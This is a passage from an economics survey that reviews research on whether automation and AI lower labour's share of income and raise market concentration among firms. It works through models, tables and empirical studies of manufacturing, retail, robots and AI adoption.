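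The 13 per cent figure holds only if the firm passes on the whole saving to customers. Large firms often face customers who are less sensitive to price, and may keep part of the saving as a higher markup. If the firm cuts its price by only 2 per cent, its sales rise by 8 per cent.

### Fixed costs in American manufacturing

Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, use fixed costs to explain why labour's share fell in American manufacturing as a whole but not at the median firm. Between 1982 and 2012, the overall share fell by about 20 percentage points. Over roughly the same period, the median firm's share rose from 71 to 74 per cent. If cheaper machines had led all firms to replace workers to the same extent, the median firm's share would have fallen too.

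A Census Bureau survey of 300,000 firms supports the idea that large firms automate more. It covered robots, dedicated equipment, specialised software and AI between 2016 and 2018. Firms in the top 1 per cent of their industry by employment were on average 1.71 times as likely to use these technologies as firms between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The ratio was about 1.7 for specialised software and 3 for robots.

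Hubmer and Restrepo also estimate capital's output elasticity for publicly listed firms in five size groups. In the 1960s and 1970s, the elasticity was between about 0.08 and 0.12 in every group. Among the largest fifth of manufacturers, it rose from 0.11 in that period to 0.31 in 2000–2016. Among the largest fifth of firms outside manufacturing, it rose from 0.09 to 0.17.

Under constant returns to scale, a rise of 0.20 in capital's elasticity means that the elasticities of labour and purchased inputs fell by 0.20 in total, but the estimates don't show how much of that fall was in labour's elasticity. They also rest on revenue data, which can make it hard to tell technology from market power. Hubmer and Restrepo avoid this problem by assuming constant returns, so their estimates would be wrong if returns to scale rose at large firms. The survey, by contrast, collected information about technology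 directly from firms of every size, but it covers only three years and didn't measure how heavily firms used the technology.

Hubmer and Restrepo build on this evidence with a task model in which a firm pays a fixed cost for each task it automates. A carmaker that wants robots to do its welding has to buy the robots and pay engineers to reorganise the plant and program the machines. The engineering costs the same however many cars the firm makes. If the firm then automates another task, it has to pay for more engineering.

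When capital gets cheaper, large and growing firms pay these costs and automate more tasks, which lowers their labour elasticity. Smaller firms keep the same division of tasks between people and machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so higher wages and cheaper machines raise the fraction of costs that goes to labour in these smaller firms. Labour's share can therefore rise at the median firm while it falls in the industry as a whole.

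In the model, capital gets cheaper both at tasks that machines already do and at tasks that people do. Progress at people's tasks can lower labour's share even when capital and labour are complements. Hubmer and Restrepo give large language models as an example of such progress.

They start the model in 1982, with all firms equally automated, and choose its inputs to match three facts about manufacturing:

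- The price of capital, adjusted for quality, fell by about two-thirds.
- Labour's share fell by 20 points.
- The largest firms were 1.71 times as likely to adopt automation technologies as those a little above the middle.

Hubmer and Restrepo do not fit the model to the rise in concentration, so they can use that rise to test it. In the data, the share of sales held by the top four firms in each manufacturing industry started at 40 per cent and grew by about 15 per cent of that level. In the model, it grows by 11 per cent, which is 75 per cent of the actual rise when both are measured in logarithms. The model also raises capital's elasticity at large manufacturers by 0.20, as in the estimates from listed companies. It is less accurate for the top twenty firms, overstating the growth in their share at 11 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the data.

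When Hubmer and Restrepo remove the fixed cost, labour's share still falls by 20 percentage points, but the top four firms' share of sales falls slightly. All firms then automate to the same extent, and the median firm's labour share drops as much as the industry's. This is the study's clearest demonstration that concentration depends on which firms automate.

The figure of 75 per cent depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the main version, new firms start with the average level of automation among existing firms. If they start with the 1982 level instead, the model explains only 42 per cent of the rise in the top four's share. Hubmer and Restrepo describe the results under this alternative as similar to the main ones, which is fair for labour's share but not for concentration. The model explains 39 per cent of the rise if the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and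 labour is 1.45.

They also assume that cheaper capital caused the whole fall in labour's share, and work out how much progress at workers' tasks that would have required. Nobody has measured that progress directly. They call the findings "possibility results", meaning that cheaper capital could have produced these patterns, but the model doesn't show that it did.

### Why retail is different

Hubmer and Restrepo extend the model in two ways to compare automation with another explanation. Markups now rise with a firm's size, and each firm can reach more customers over time, for example through online marketing. Wider access to customers makes competition tougher, which moves sales towards the most productive firms. The table shows the effect of each change on its own between 1982 and 2012. The concentration figures for manufacturing cover the top four firms in each industry, and those for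 retail are an average for the top four and the top twenty.

| | Manufacturing | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall in labour's share** | | |
| Actual | 20 points | 13 points |
| Cheaper capital alone | 21 points | 12 points |
| Wider access to customers alone | None | 2 points |
| **Growth in the leading firms' share of sales** | | |
| Actual | 15% | 73% |
| Cheaper capital alone | 8% | 7% |
| Wider access to customers alone | 7% | 62% |

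In manufacturing, cheaper capital explains all of the fall in labour's share but only a little over half of the rise in concentration. In retail, it explains nearly all of the fall in labour's share and about an eighth of the rise in concentration.

The difference comes partly from how evenly firms automate in the model. With cheaper capital alone, the largest firms in manufacturing adopt 1.62 times as much automation as those a little above the middle, compared with 1.12 times in retail. Retail is thus close to the case where every firm adopts. Its labour share falls by 12 points, and its leading firms gain little. The retailers that grew did so mainly by reaching more customers. Hubmer and Restrepo cite research finding that American retail firms increased their number of establishments by about a fifth between 1977 and 2013, while manufacturers increased theirs by less than 2 per cent.

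This division assumes that nothing else affected concentration. Hubmer and Restrepo choose the increase in access to customers so that the model matches the rise in concentration, which means the calculation would count any other cause, such as mergers, as wider access. It is also a weaker test than the earlier calculation, because the extended model matches the concentration data by construction.

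### Superstar firms

The best-known rival explanation is that sales moved to firms that already had low labour shares. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2019), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, start from the identity that labour's share equals its output elasticity divided by the markup. In their model, all firms have the same elasticity, but the most productive ones are larger and charge higher markups, so a smaller part of their income goes to workers. If customers become more sensitive to price, perhaps because they can compare prices online, sales shift towards these "superstar" firms.

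For example, suppose labour's elasticity is 0.66 at two firms. The first has a markup of 1.10 and a labour share of 60 per cent, and the second has a markup of 1.32 and a labour share of 50 per cent. If the second firm's part of the industry's value added grows from 40 to 60 per cent, the industry's labour share falls from 56 to 54 per cent. Concentration has risen and labour's share has fallen, but labour's elasticity has not changed.

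Tougher competition also forces each firm to lower its markup, which raises labour's share within firms. The industry's labour share falls only if the shift of sales between firms outweighs this rise. In the version of the theory that Hubmer and Restrepo use, a fall requires a few firms to be exceptionally productive. They find that retail fits this description better than manufacturing does.

Autor and colleagues test the theory with census data on American firms in six broad sectors since 1982. Labour's share fell mainly because sales and value added moved to firms with lower labour shares, and it fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. These industries also had faster productivity growth and more innovation, which is evidence against the idea that concentration rose mainly because regulators allowed competition to weaken. The patterns are similar in other rich countries.

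We would see the same patterns if large firms automated more. An automating firm gains sales while its labour share falls, so concentration and labour's share move in opposite directions across industries, and productivity grows fastest where automation is greatest. Autor and colleagues themselves mention expensive software as a possible reason for superstar firms, citing Walmart's investment in systems to manage its stock and deliveries. We therefore can't tell which explanation is right from a correlation between concentration and labour's share. We need separate estimates of the elasticity and the markup at large firms.

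The two explanations may also be parts of one process. In Desazars's model, all firms start at the same size but differ in how much it costs them to change their technology. When capital gets cheaper, the firms that can change most easily become more capital-intensive, undercut their competitors and win sales. As they grow, they raise their markups. When the model is calibrated to listed American firms from 1980 to 2019, labour's share falls by 5.6 percentage points, of which 5.2 go to profits and 0.4 to capital.

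In the model by Hubmer and Restrepo, by contrast, capital gets most of what labour loses. The two models start from the same kind of technical change, but a decomposition of labour's share would give very different results in each. If Desazars is right, it would show mostly higher markups, even though uneven automation caused them. The models also differ on which firms gain. Hubmer and Restrepo assume that firms automate because they are already large, whereas in Desazars's model automation is what makes them large, so a small firm that adopts new technology quickly could overtake the leaders.

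### Firms whose labour share falls as they grow

Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, follow American manufacturing establishments, such as factories, from 1967 to 2012. In 2012, half of manufacturing's value added came from establishments with a labour share below 32 per cent, down from 62 per cent in 1967. Employment shifted to low-share establishments much less than value added did.

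They compare three ways this could have happened, using establishments that operated throughout the period. Labour's share at these establishments fell by 22 percentage points between 1982 and 2012.

If large establishments had cut their labour shares while market shares stayed the same, the overall labour share would have fallen by only 4 points. If each establishment had instead kept its 1982 labour share while sales shifted as they actually did, the overall share would have risen from 55 to 60 per cent. So the establishments that started with low labour shares did not, on average, gain market share. The remaining fall of about 23 points comes from establishments whose labour share fell as they grew, which Kehrig and Vincent call "rising stars".

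The sample for these tests covers only about a twelfth of manufacturing's value added. But when Kehrig and Vincent repeat the second test with all establishments, including those that opened or closed, the shift in sales still explains only 1 of 19 points. The results for whole firms are similar. This is strong evidence against the simplest superstar story, in which the same firms have low labour shares throughout and gradually gain a larger share of sales. It does not rule out a version in which firms raise their markups as they grow.

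We would expect to see rising stars if firms automate as they expand, but two other findings fit automation less well. Kehrig and Vincent study the fifth of establishments with the lowest labour shares in each industry and year. Nearly 60 per cent of these are no longer in that group five years later. On average, their labour share falls for five years and then rises by almost as much. A factory that has installed robots doesn't usually give the work back to people a few years later, so a lasting fall in labour's elasticity can't explain most of this movement.

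Some of the rebound is expected because of how Kehrig and Vincent choose the establishments. A factory with one exceptionally good year has a low labour share that year and a more normal one before and after. But the falls and rebounds have grown over time, which the selection alone can't explain.

Low-share establishments also charge more than their competitors for similar products, and their prices rise as their labour share falls. If automation were the main reason for their growth, they should be cutting prices, as in the calculation where a 3 per cent saving raised sales by 13 per cent. Kehrig and Vincent conclude that demand played a large part, for example through a popular new product or a strong brand. They can measure prices only for products whose quantity can be measured in physical units, and a higher price may partly reflect better quality.

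Their data on pay and employment are also relevant to the argument about hiring costs. In the five years before an establishment joins the low-share group, its value added grows much faster than other establishments', but its employment and wages do not. Since these establishments grew without hiring more than others did, the need to raise wages can't have held them back much. They also pay about the same as their competitors, so low wages don't explain their low labour shares.

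Hubmer and Restrepo's model can reproduce part of this pattern. With constant markups, rising stars lower manufacturing's labour share by 7 points, far less than in the data. When markups rise with firm size, rising stars lower it by 21 points. A firm that has a run of high productivity automates some tasks and raises its markup. When its productivity returns to normal, its markup falls but the tasks stay automated, so labour's share recovers only partly. Hubmer and Restrepo say they would have to add changes in demand to explain the rising prices.

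Temporary movements in the labour share can therefore have different causes from a lasting trend. A low labour share at one firm in one year is weak evidence of automation, because it may soon reverse. If an industry's labour share stays low for decades, possible explanations include automation and deeper, more frequent temporary falls at individual firms. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same firms for ten years or more after they automate.

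### Robots, and when concentration can fall again

Robots offer a narrower test, because researchers can count them. Firooz, Liu and Wang compare 12 American manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018 in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. They measure concentration as the share of sales going to the top 1 per cent of listed firms, which averages about 31 per cent. An industry with about ten times as many robots per worker as another has a top-firm share about 5 percentage points higher, after accounting for lasting differences between industries and changes common to all of them.

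Growing concentration or some third factor could lead firms to buy robots, so Firooz and colleagues also predict robot use from earlier robot use in the same industries in five European countries. The estimate then rises to about 9 points. They find no significant link between robots and the top firms' share of employment, which fits the idea that these firms grow by adding machines instead of people. However, the estimates for sales and employment are too imprecise to distinguish statistically. They also say their results are not direct evidence of causation, and something that affected the same industry in both Europe and America could also explain the link between robots and concentration.

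To estimate how much robots could have contributed to the rise in manufacturing concentration, Firooz and colleagues build a model in which firms pay a fixed cost in every period that they use robots. The model matches survey data showing that 8.7 per cent of American manufacturers use robots and that these firms employ 45 per cent of the sector's workers. In the model, a 40 per cent fall in the price of robots, about what happened between 2002 and 2016, raises the top firms' share of sales by 1.5 percentage points. They calculate that this is 49 per cent of the actual rise in concentration.

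The estimate depends heavily on how firms set prices. If markups are constant, the same fall in robot prices explains 95 per cent of the rise, which Firooz and colleagues consider implausible. The share is smaller when markups rise with firm size, because the top firms keep some of their savings as profit and expand less. The estimate also depends on the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, which is 2.03 in this version of the model, lower than the 3.6 mentioned earlier. Firooz and colleagues report that values between 3 and 4.5 would give robots a larger role.

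The 49 per cent for robots and the 75 per cent for all capital shouldn't be added together, because they cover different periods and robots are part of the capital in Hubmer and Restrepo's model. Fixed costs are essential in both models. Without them, every firm in the robot model uses robots, and cheaper robots don't change concentration.

Cheaper technology can even reduce concentration. When the price of robots falls, firms that already use them save money and expand, but robots also become worth the fixed cost for some medium-sized firms. While few firms use robots, the savings of existing users have a larger effect than new adoption, and concentration rises. Once robots are cheap enough for many medium-sized firms to adopt, these firms win back sales, and a further fall in price can lower the top firms' share.

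The same reasoning applies to AI, but its fixed costs may differ greatly from those of robots. Training its own model or rebuilding its operations around AI costs a firm a large fixed sum, but subscribing to an AI service costs much less up front, so small competitors can follow sooner. If most firms rent similar services and use them equally well, labour's elasticity could fall a long way while concentration rises only briefly, or not at all.

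## Testing whether AI raises concentration

AI could raise concentration, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which firms adopt it and how much they save. To find out what has happened so far, economists compare industries:

change in concentration = b × change in AI use + effects of sector, initial size and wages + error

They measure each change over several years, because firms take time to benefit from AI. If b is positive, concentration rose more in industries that took up more AI. Controlling for the sector means comparing furniture shops with clothes shops, for example, rather than with steelmakers.

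A positive b doesn't prove that AI raised concentration. Large firms that were already growing faster than their rivals may have had more money to spend on AI. The growth of online shopping may have helped the leading firms and given them data worth analysing with AI. Even if AI is the cause, it may have helped large firms develop new products without replacing any workers. To connect concentration with labour's output elasticity, researchers would also have to show that the firms using AI came to depend less on labour.

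### The early link, from 2010 to 2018

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, study the years before generative AI. They use résumés covering nearly two-thirds of full-time American employees to count workers with AI skills at listed firms outside the technology sector. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of these workers goes with 19.5 per cent more growth in sales and 18.1 per cent more growth in employment between 2010 and 2018.

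After controlling for firms' initial characteristics, Babina and colleagues find that AI raised sales by about 20 per cent at the largest third of listed firms and 18 per cent at the middle third, but they find no effect at the smallest third. The benefits therefore weren't limited to a few superstar firms. However, even the smallest listed firms are much larger than most businesses.

There is good evidence that AI caused this growth. Firms that invested in AI hadn't been growing faster beforehand, and their sales rose only two to three years after they invested. Investment in robots and other information technology doesn't explain the result. Like Hampole and colleagues, Babina and colleagues compare firms by where they recruit, and find faster growth at firms that had long hired from universities strong in AI research.

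The evidence on concentration is weaker. Across 275 industries, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI workers goes with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the top listed firm's share of sales and about 120 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. With controls for industry size and wages, both estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The link is stronger in census data for 2012 to 2017, which include private firms, although the measure of AI still comes from listed firms. Babina and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the rise in concentration, because their comparison of universities applies to firm growth and not to industries.

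These results also don't suggest that labour's elasticity fell. Sales and employment grew by similar amounts, so sales per worker didn't change. If AI had replaced many workers, sales per worker should have risen. Costs rose in line with sales, and markups stayed the same. The firms registered about 13 per cent more trademarks and 23 per cent more product patents. Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped firms grow mainly by making it cheaper to develop new products.

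### The link fades after 2019

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) repeats the test for 2010 to 2018 and extends it to 2025. It is a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, marked as an incomplete draft. It measures AI use by the share of firms' online job advertisements that mention AI skills, and concentration by the sales of listed firms.

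The main sample excludes industries with fewer than five listed firms, which leaves fewer than 90 industries. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in industries where AI's share of job advertisements grew by one standard deviation more.

| | Main sample, 2010–18 | Main sample, 2019–25 | All industries, 2010–18 | All industries, 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of industries | 88 | 86 | 170 | 160 |
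| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points | +5.6 points | −1.8 points |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +30% | +0.6% | +23% | −2% |
| Markup | +5% | +4% | −0.2% | +4% |

Firooz, Leduc and Liu estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI raises the logarithm of the Herfindahl index by 0.26 in the first period and 0.006 in the second. The margin of error on the later estimate rules out a rise in the index of more than about 9 per cent, so the link seems to have weakened. However, they calculate that margin from only 13 broad sectors, which tends to make it too small. A standard deviation may also represent a different amount of AI in each period.

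In both periods, markups in the main sample rose more in industries with more AI. The draft describes the results as robust to including all industries, but in that larger sample the link between AI and markups disappears for 2010 to 2018.

Job advertisements are an increasingly poor measure of AI use. They identify firms that hire people to build or adapt AI, but a law firm can give every lawyer a chatbot without advertising any AI jobs. If small firms mostly rent AI, job advertisements miss much of AI's recent spread. The search terms used to identify AI jobs may also pick up unrelated ones, because they include "PPO", a method for training AI but also a common type of American health insurance, and "transformers", which are also electrical equipment.

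Measuring concentration using only listed firms can also mislead. Suppose the listed firms in an industry have sales of 100, of which the leader has 40, and private firms also have sales of 100. If private firms take sales of 20 from the smaller listed firms, the leader's share of listed sales rises from 40 to 50 per cent, but its share of the whole industry stays at 20 per cent. Data on listed firms also exclude small private firms that use AI to win customers from the leader.

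The pandemic may also explain the change after 2019. It moved sales between firms in ways unrelated to AI, which could have hidden a link that still existed.

The link with markups may also reflect technology instead of market power. Firooz, Leduc and Liu calculate the change in a firm's markup from its sales divided by its cost of goods sold, assuming that the elasticity of the inputs in that cost is constant. A 4 per cent increase in the markup means, for example, that the cost of goods sold falls from 70 to 67 per cent of sales. That could happen without prices rising relative to costs if AI replaced production workers and firms recorded their spending on AI as overheads.

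### A model in which concentration rises and then falls

To explain why the link faded, Firooz, Leduc and Liu build a model in which firms differ in productivity. A firm can produce with ordinary workers alone, or it can pay a fixed cost to use AI as well. The fixed cost represents expenses such as reorganising production and training staff. The output of a firm that uses AI is

Y = A × [m × X^ρ + (1 − m) × U^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

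Here A is the firm's productivity, U is its workers without AI skills, X is a bundle of AI and workers with AI skills, and m is the weight on that bundle. The elasticity of substitution between X and U, σ, is 3.6, so AI replaces workers without AI skills much more readily than ordinary capital does in most estimates.

The most productive firms adopt AI first, and concentration rises as they expand, as in Firooz, Liu and Wang's model of robots. Concentration falls once AI is cheap enough for many smaller firms to adopt it.

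In the calibrated model, the share of sales going to the top tenth of firms peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI. About 18 per cent of US firms currently use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey, so Firooz, Leduc and Liu expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further.

Markups can keep rising after concentration starts to fall. In the model, large firms keep part of any cost saving as a higher markup. When cheaper AI drives adoption, the average markup rises throughout. When a lower fixed cost drives it instead, existing users save nothing per unit, and the average markup eventually falls along with concentration. Because markups in the data have continued to rise with AI, Firooz, Leduc and Liu infer that cheaper AI has been the main driver of adoption.

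The timing is a problem for this explanation. Highfill and Samuels estimate that only about 5 per cent of private companies used AI in production in 2021 and 2022, so adoption was probably below 15 per cent for most of the period from 2019 to 2025. The model predicts that greater AI use would still have gone with higher concentration in those years, but the link was close to zero.

Some industries may have passed the peak early while others were still approaching it, and their effects would then cancel out in the average. Firooz, Leduc and Liu could check this by estimating b separately for industries with low and high initial use of AI. Under the model, b should be positive in the first group and negative in the second.

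### What the model implies for labour's share

The model's calibration implies only a small fall in labour's output elasticity so far. AI jobs make up 2.56 per cent of employment, and firms that use AI employ 33.8 per cent of workers, so 7.6 per cent of the staff at these firms have AI skills. These workers earn 1.61 times as much as ordinary workers, and for every 70 dollars of their pay, the firm spends 30 dollars on AI itself.

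Of every 100 dollars that a firm with AI spends on labour and AI, about 84 go to ordinary workers, 11 to workers with AI skills and 5 to AI. The model has constant returns to scale and no other inputs, so labour's output elasticity is 1 at firms without AI and 0.95 at firms with it.

The same figures imply that AI cuts a firm's unit costs by about 6 per cent. In the model, the ratio of the unit cost of a firm with AI to that of an equally productive firm without it is ordinary workers' share of spending raised to the power 1/(σ − 1). That is 0.84^(1/2.65), or about 0.94.

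A simplified version of the model shows how labour's elasticity and concentration change as AI spreads. In this version, the fixed cost falls, so firms adopt AI in order of productivity, while wages and the price of AI stay the same. Every firm faces a demand elasticity of 7.2, the value that Firooz, Leduc and Liu use for a firm of average size.

| Firms that use AI | Top tenth of firms' share of sales | Average labour elasticity |
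|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 31% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 34% | 0.98 |
| 18% | 32% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.96 |
| All | 25% | 0.95 |

By the time a tenth of firms use AI, labour's elasticity has fallen by less than 2 per cent, but the largest firms' share of sales has risen by a third. By the time every firm uses it, labour's elasticity has fallen by 5 per cent and the largest firms have lost all the share they gained.

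In the full model, higher markups at large firms lower labour's share further. An average-sized firm without AI has a markup of 1.16 and a labour share of 86 per cent. A firm that produces twice as much and uses AI has a markup of 1.20 and a labour share of 80 per cent. These shares are high because the model leaves out ordinary capital and materials, and the calculation ignores firms' income from selling data. Labour's lower output elasticity at the firm with AI explains about three-fifths of the gap between the two firms, and the higher markup explains the rest.

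The model can't represent AI that does almost all of a firm's work. However cheap AI becomes, 70 per cent of spending on the AI bundle goes to workers with AI skills, so labour's elasticity can't fall below 0.7. Firooz, Leduc and Liu set this percentage in advance instead of estimating it.

### How reliable the turning point is

The forecast that concentration will fall depends on AI adoption being 18 per cent, just above the 15 per cent at which concentration peaks, and both figures are uncertain. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites research showing how much measured adoption depends on the survey question. Seven per cent of American firms say they use AI to produce goods or services, while 17 per cent say they use it in any business function.

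The model's fixed cost seems closer to the cost of a thorough reorganisation than to that of a chatbot subscription. By that standard, adoption is low even among large companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) estimates from annual reports that 11 per cent of these companies had integrated AI deeply into their business processes in 2025. Two-thirds of those that had were technology companies.

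The calibrated model also gives an adoption rate of 15.2 per cent rather than 18 per cent. That lower rate puts the present economy almost exactly at the peak, but if Firooz, Leduc and Liu recalibrated the model to match the higher rate, the peak could move too.

The peak also depends on how we measure concentration. In the simplified model, the top tenth's share peaks at exactly 10 per cent adoption, because after that every new adopter is outside the top tenth. If we measured the share of the top 1 per cent instead, the peak would be at 1 per cent. The Herfindahl index has no such cut-off, but its peak moves a long way when the assumptions change:

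| Assumption changed in the simplified model | Adoption rate at which the Herfindahl index peaks |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| AI cuts unit costs by 10 per cent instead of 6 | 9% |
| Demand elasticity is 5 instead of 7.2 | 22% |
| Productivity varies twice as much between firms | 2% |

With a demand elasticity of 5, an economy at 18 per cent adoption hasn't yet reached the peak, but it would have passed it long ago if productivity varied twice as much. Firooz, Leduc and Liu base the variation on estimates of how much productivity fluctuates over time, but the peak depends on how much productivity differs between firms, which may be greater.

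These calculations cover only a fall in the fixed cost. When AI itself gets cheaper, the peak comes later, because the largest firms' savings keep growing.

The elasticity of 3.6 is also uncertain. Firooz, Leduc and Liu choose it to match two trends between 2010 and 2025. AI's share of job advertisements rose more than fivefold, and the relative price of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, fell by a factor of about 43. But the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) finds that the price of using language models of a given quality fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, while chip prices would have fallen by about 43 per cent at the rate Firooz, Leduc and Liu assume. If the price of AI fell more than they assume and AI's share of job advertisements rose by the same amount, the elasticity should be lower.

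The model gives a good reason to expect concentration to rise and then fall, but we can't use it to determine whether the economy is before or after the peak.

### Whether AI favours large or small firms

Large firms have more data, which may make AI more useful to them. Firooz, Leduc and Liu extend their model to let firms improve AI with data from their own production. Concentration still rises and then falls. But in their equations, a firm's cost of producing one more unit doesn't depend on how much it already produces. The extension therefore leaves out the possibility that a firm's costs keep falling as it grows and collects more data, which could let the largest firms stay ahead even after all firms have adopted AI.

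Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, argue that AI's effect on concentration depends on which part of the technology improves. In their model, firms learn from raw data, but a firm with too little computing power gets overloaded by it. Cheaper computing therefore gives the most help to firms with a lot of data. Access to data that others have already processed helps other firms catch up, because they need less computing power to use it.

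Mihet and colleagues test these predictions with data from 2000 to 2023. They study the 2006 launch of Amazon Web Services, which let firms rent computing power, and the 2017 introduction of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They find, as predicted, that Amazon Web Services favoured large firms with a lot of data and that the transformer favoured smaller firms.

A rented language model resembles processed data because the supplier has already trained it on vast amounts of text. This could help explain why the link between AI and concentration faded after 2019. But each event happened only once, and other changes in those years may also have affected firms with a lot of data differently from other firms.

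A firm can gain an advantage from its data without training its own AI model. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of documents from its past projects. Coding errors halved, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant, but they can't buy KPMG's archive.

Large firms are also still more likely to adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) studies the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for organisations, at listed American companies. Companies in the top 5 per cent of their industry by revenue are 11.3 percentage points more likely to subscribe, but among subscribers, larger companies use it less per employee. Differences in adoption rates may therefore overstate how much more large firms benefit from AI.

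AI can help small firms most by reducing the number of people needed to start a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares areas within the same city before and after the release of ChatGPT. Areas with more AI expertise gained about eight more small firms per quarter on average, while fewer large firms started there.

New firms don't lower concentration much unless together they win a substantial share of the market. Suppose an industry has a Herfindahl index of 2,000. If eight new firms each win 0.1 per cent of sales, taken from existing firms in proportion to their size, the index falls only to 1,968. If a hundred do, it falls to 1,621. We would need data on the new firms' sales to know whether they have affected concentration much.

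Evidence from other rich countries is also mixed. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study, finds no significant link between using older kinds of AI and greater market power. For generative AI, it finds opportunities for smaller firms but also advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities.

Small firms can probably keep up with large ones more easily by renting AI than they could in the 2010s, when using AI meant hiring scarce specialists. Large firms are most likely to keep their lead where AI's value depends on records that only they have, as at KPMG.

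### Concentration among AI suppliers

A few companies could dominate the supply of AI without any increase in concentration among the firms that use it. If one supplier sold the same service to every law firm at the same price, it would have a monopoly on AI, but small law firms might compete better than before. In *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a policy brief that argues against broad new regulation, Fruits and Stout (2026) expect this combination in many markets.

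Suppliers' pricing can still affect which users grow. A high fixed subscription fee discourages small firms, while a high charge per use mostly raises costs for firms that use AI heavily. Regulating only one type of fee may not help. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a supplier that charges two fees and finds that capping one shifts its profits to the other.

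Firooz, Leduc and Liu assume that many suppliers sell different versions of AI at a markup of 1.5, and that new suppliers enter whenever it is profitable. This leaves out the possibility of a dominant supplier. In their model, quadrupling the number of suppliers halves the cost of AI to users, because users benefit from variety. If a few suppliers could keep others out and hold prices up, fewer small firms would adopt AI, and concentration among the firms that use it could stay high for longer.

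Competition between developers of AI models currently looks strong. In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD reports that a model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months. But it also warns that the markets for hardware and data are much more concentrated, so today's leading companies could become entrenched.

Technology industries need separate analysis because their firms sell AI as well as use it. *Competition in the age of AI* finds that sales are more concentrated where fewer firms account for AI innovation. It also finds that markups grew faster at firms with AI patents, especially in information and communications technology. A software industry can therefore become more concentrated because one firm sells a successful AI product, even if AI hasn't replaced any workers in that industry. Babina and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by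 excluding technology firms.

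## Projecting labour's share as AI takes over more tasks

How far labour's share will fall depends mainly on how many more tasks AI takes over. Economists project the fall with task models, which need assumptions about which tasks AI will be able to do, what each one costs to automate, how fast those costs will fall, and how easily tasks substitute for each other.

Suppose labour's share is 60 per cent and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. Over ten years, AI takes over tasks that account for a fifth of pay, at half the cost of a worker. The cost of the tasks that machines already do also halves relative to wages. By the share formula, halving a task's cost cuts spending on it to 0.5^0.5, or 71 per cent, of its old level relative to other tasks. For every 100 dollars that firms used to spend:

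- tasks that people still do cost 48 dollars
- tasks that machines already did cost 40 × 0.71, or 28.3 dollars
- newly automated tasks cost 12 × 0.71, or 8.5 dollars

Labour's share is then 48/84.8, or 57 per cent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Labour's share after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| AI takes over 5 per cent of paid work instead of 20 | 65% |
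| AI takes over 50 per cent of paid work | 38% |
| AI does the new tasks at a twentieth of a worker's cost instead of half | 61% |
| Existing machine tasks get no cheaper | 50% |
| σ is 0.3 | 60% |
| σ is 0.8 | 51% |
| σ is 2 | 32% |

Labour's share depends most on how much work AI takes over. The share varies by about 27 points when AI takes over between 5 and 50 per cent of work, compared with 9 points when σ is between 0.3 and 0.8, the range that evidence on ordinary capital supports. A σ of 2 would lower the share a great deal, but that value needs separate evidence.

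### Which tasks are worth automating

AI can do many tasks that would cost firms more to automate than they would save. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) gives the example of a visual task that takes up about 6 per cent of a baker's duties. A bakery with five bakers, each earning 48,000 dollars, would save about 14,000 dollars a year by automating it, far less than the cost of a computer-vision system. At the prices of the time, firms could profitably automate only 23 per cent, measured by pay, of the work exposed to computer vision.

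Firms can also automate part of a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) study 420 visual tasks and find that each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm may therefore let AI handle the easy cases and pay people to do the rest. If AI handles 80 per cent of the images in an inspection job, a projection that assigns the whole job to AI overstates the fall in labour's share.

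*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, lets firms automate a hard task early by paying more to run the AI. If a task needs ten times as much training as the largest model has had, the cost of running the AI on it rises by a factor of 10^m, which is about 3 if m is 0.5 and 100 if m is 2. As developers train larger models, this extra cost shrinks and more tasks become worth automating.

### A projection for computer vision

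Lashkari and colleagues base their projection on the costs of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. To automate a task, a firm pays a fixed cost to train a model and a running cost each time it uses the model. To estimate these costs, the researchers trained existing vision models further on particular tasks and measured how accuracy rose with computing power. They also used a language model to rate how complex each task is and how many errors are acceptable. According to an earlier abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, there were 1,920 tasks.

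A firm automates a task if it does the task often enough to cover the fixed cost:

number of uses × (labour cost per use − running cost per use) > fixed cost

For example, suppose training the AI costs $100,000 a year, and each inspection costs 11 cents with a worker and 1 cent with AI. Automation saves money if the firm does more than a million inspections a year. If cheaper computing halves the cost of both training and running the AI, the threshold falls to about 480,000.

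Lashkari and colleagues match the model to firms' use of computer vision in 2023 and assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate. They project that by 2035, 23 per cent of firms will use computer vision and that these firms will employ 60 per cent of workers. The average adopter would therefore employ about five times as many workers as the average non-adopter.

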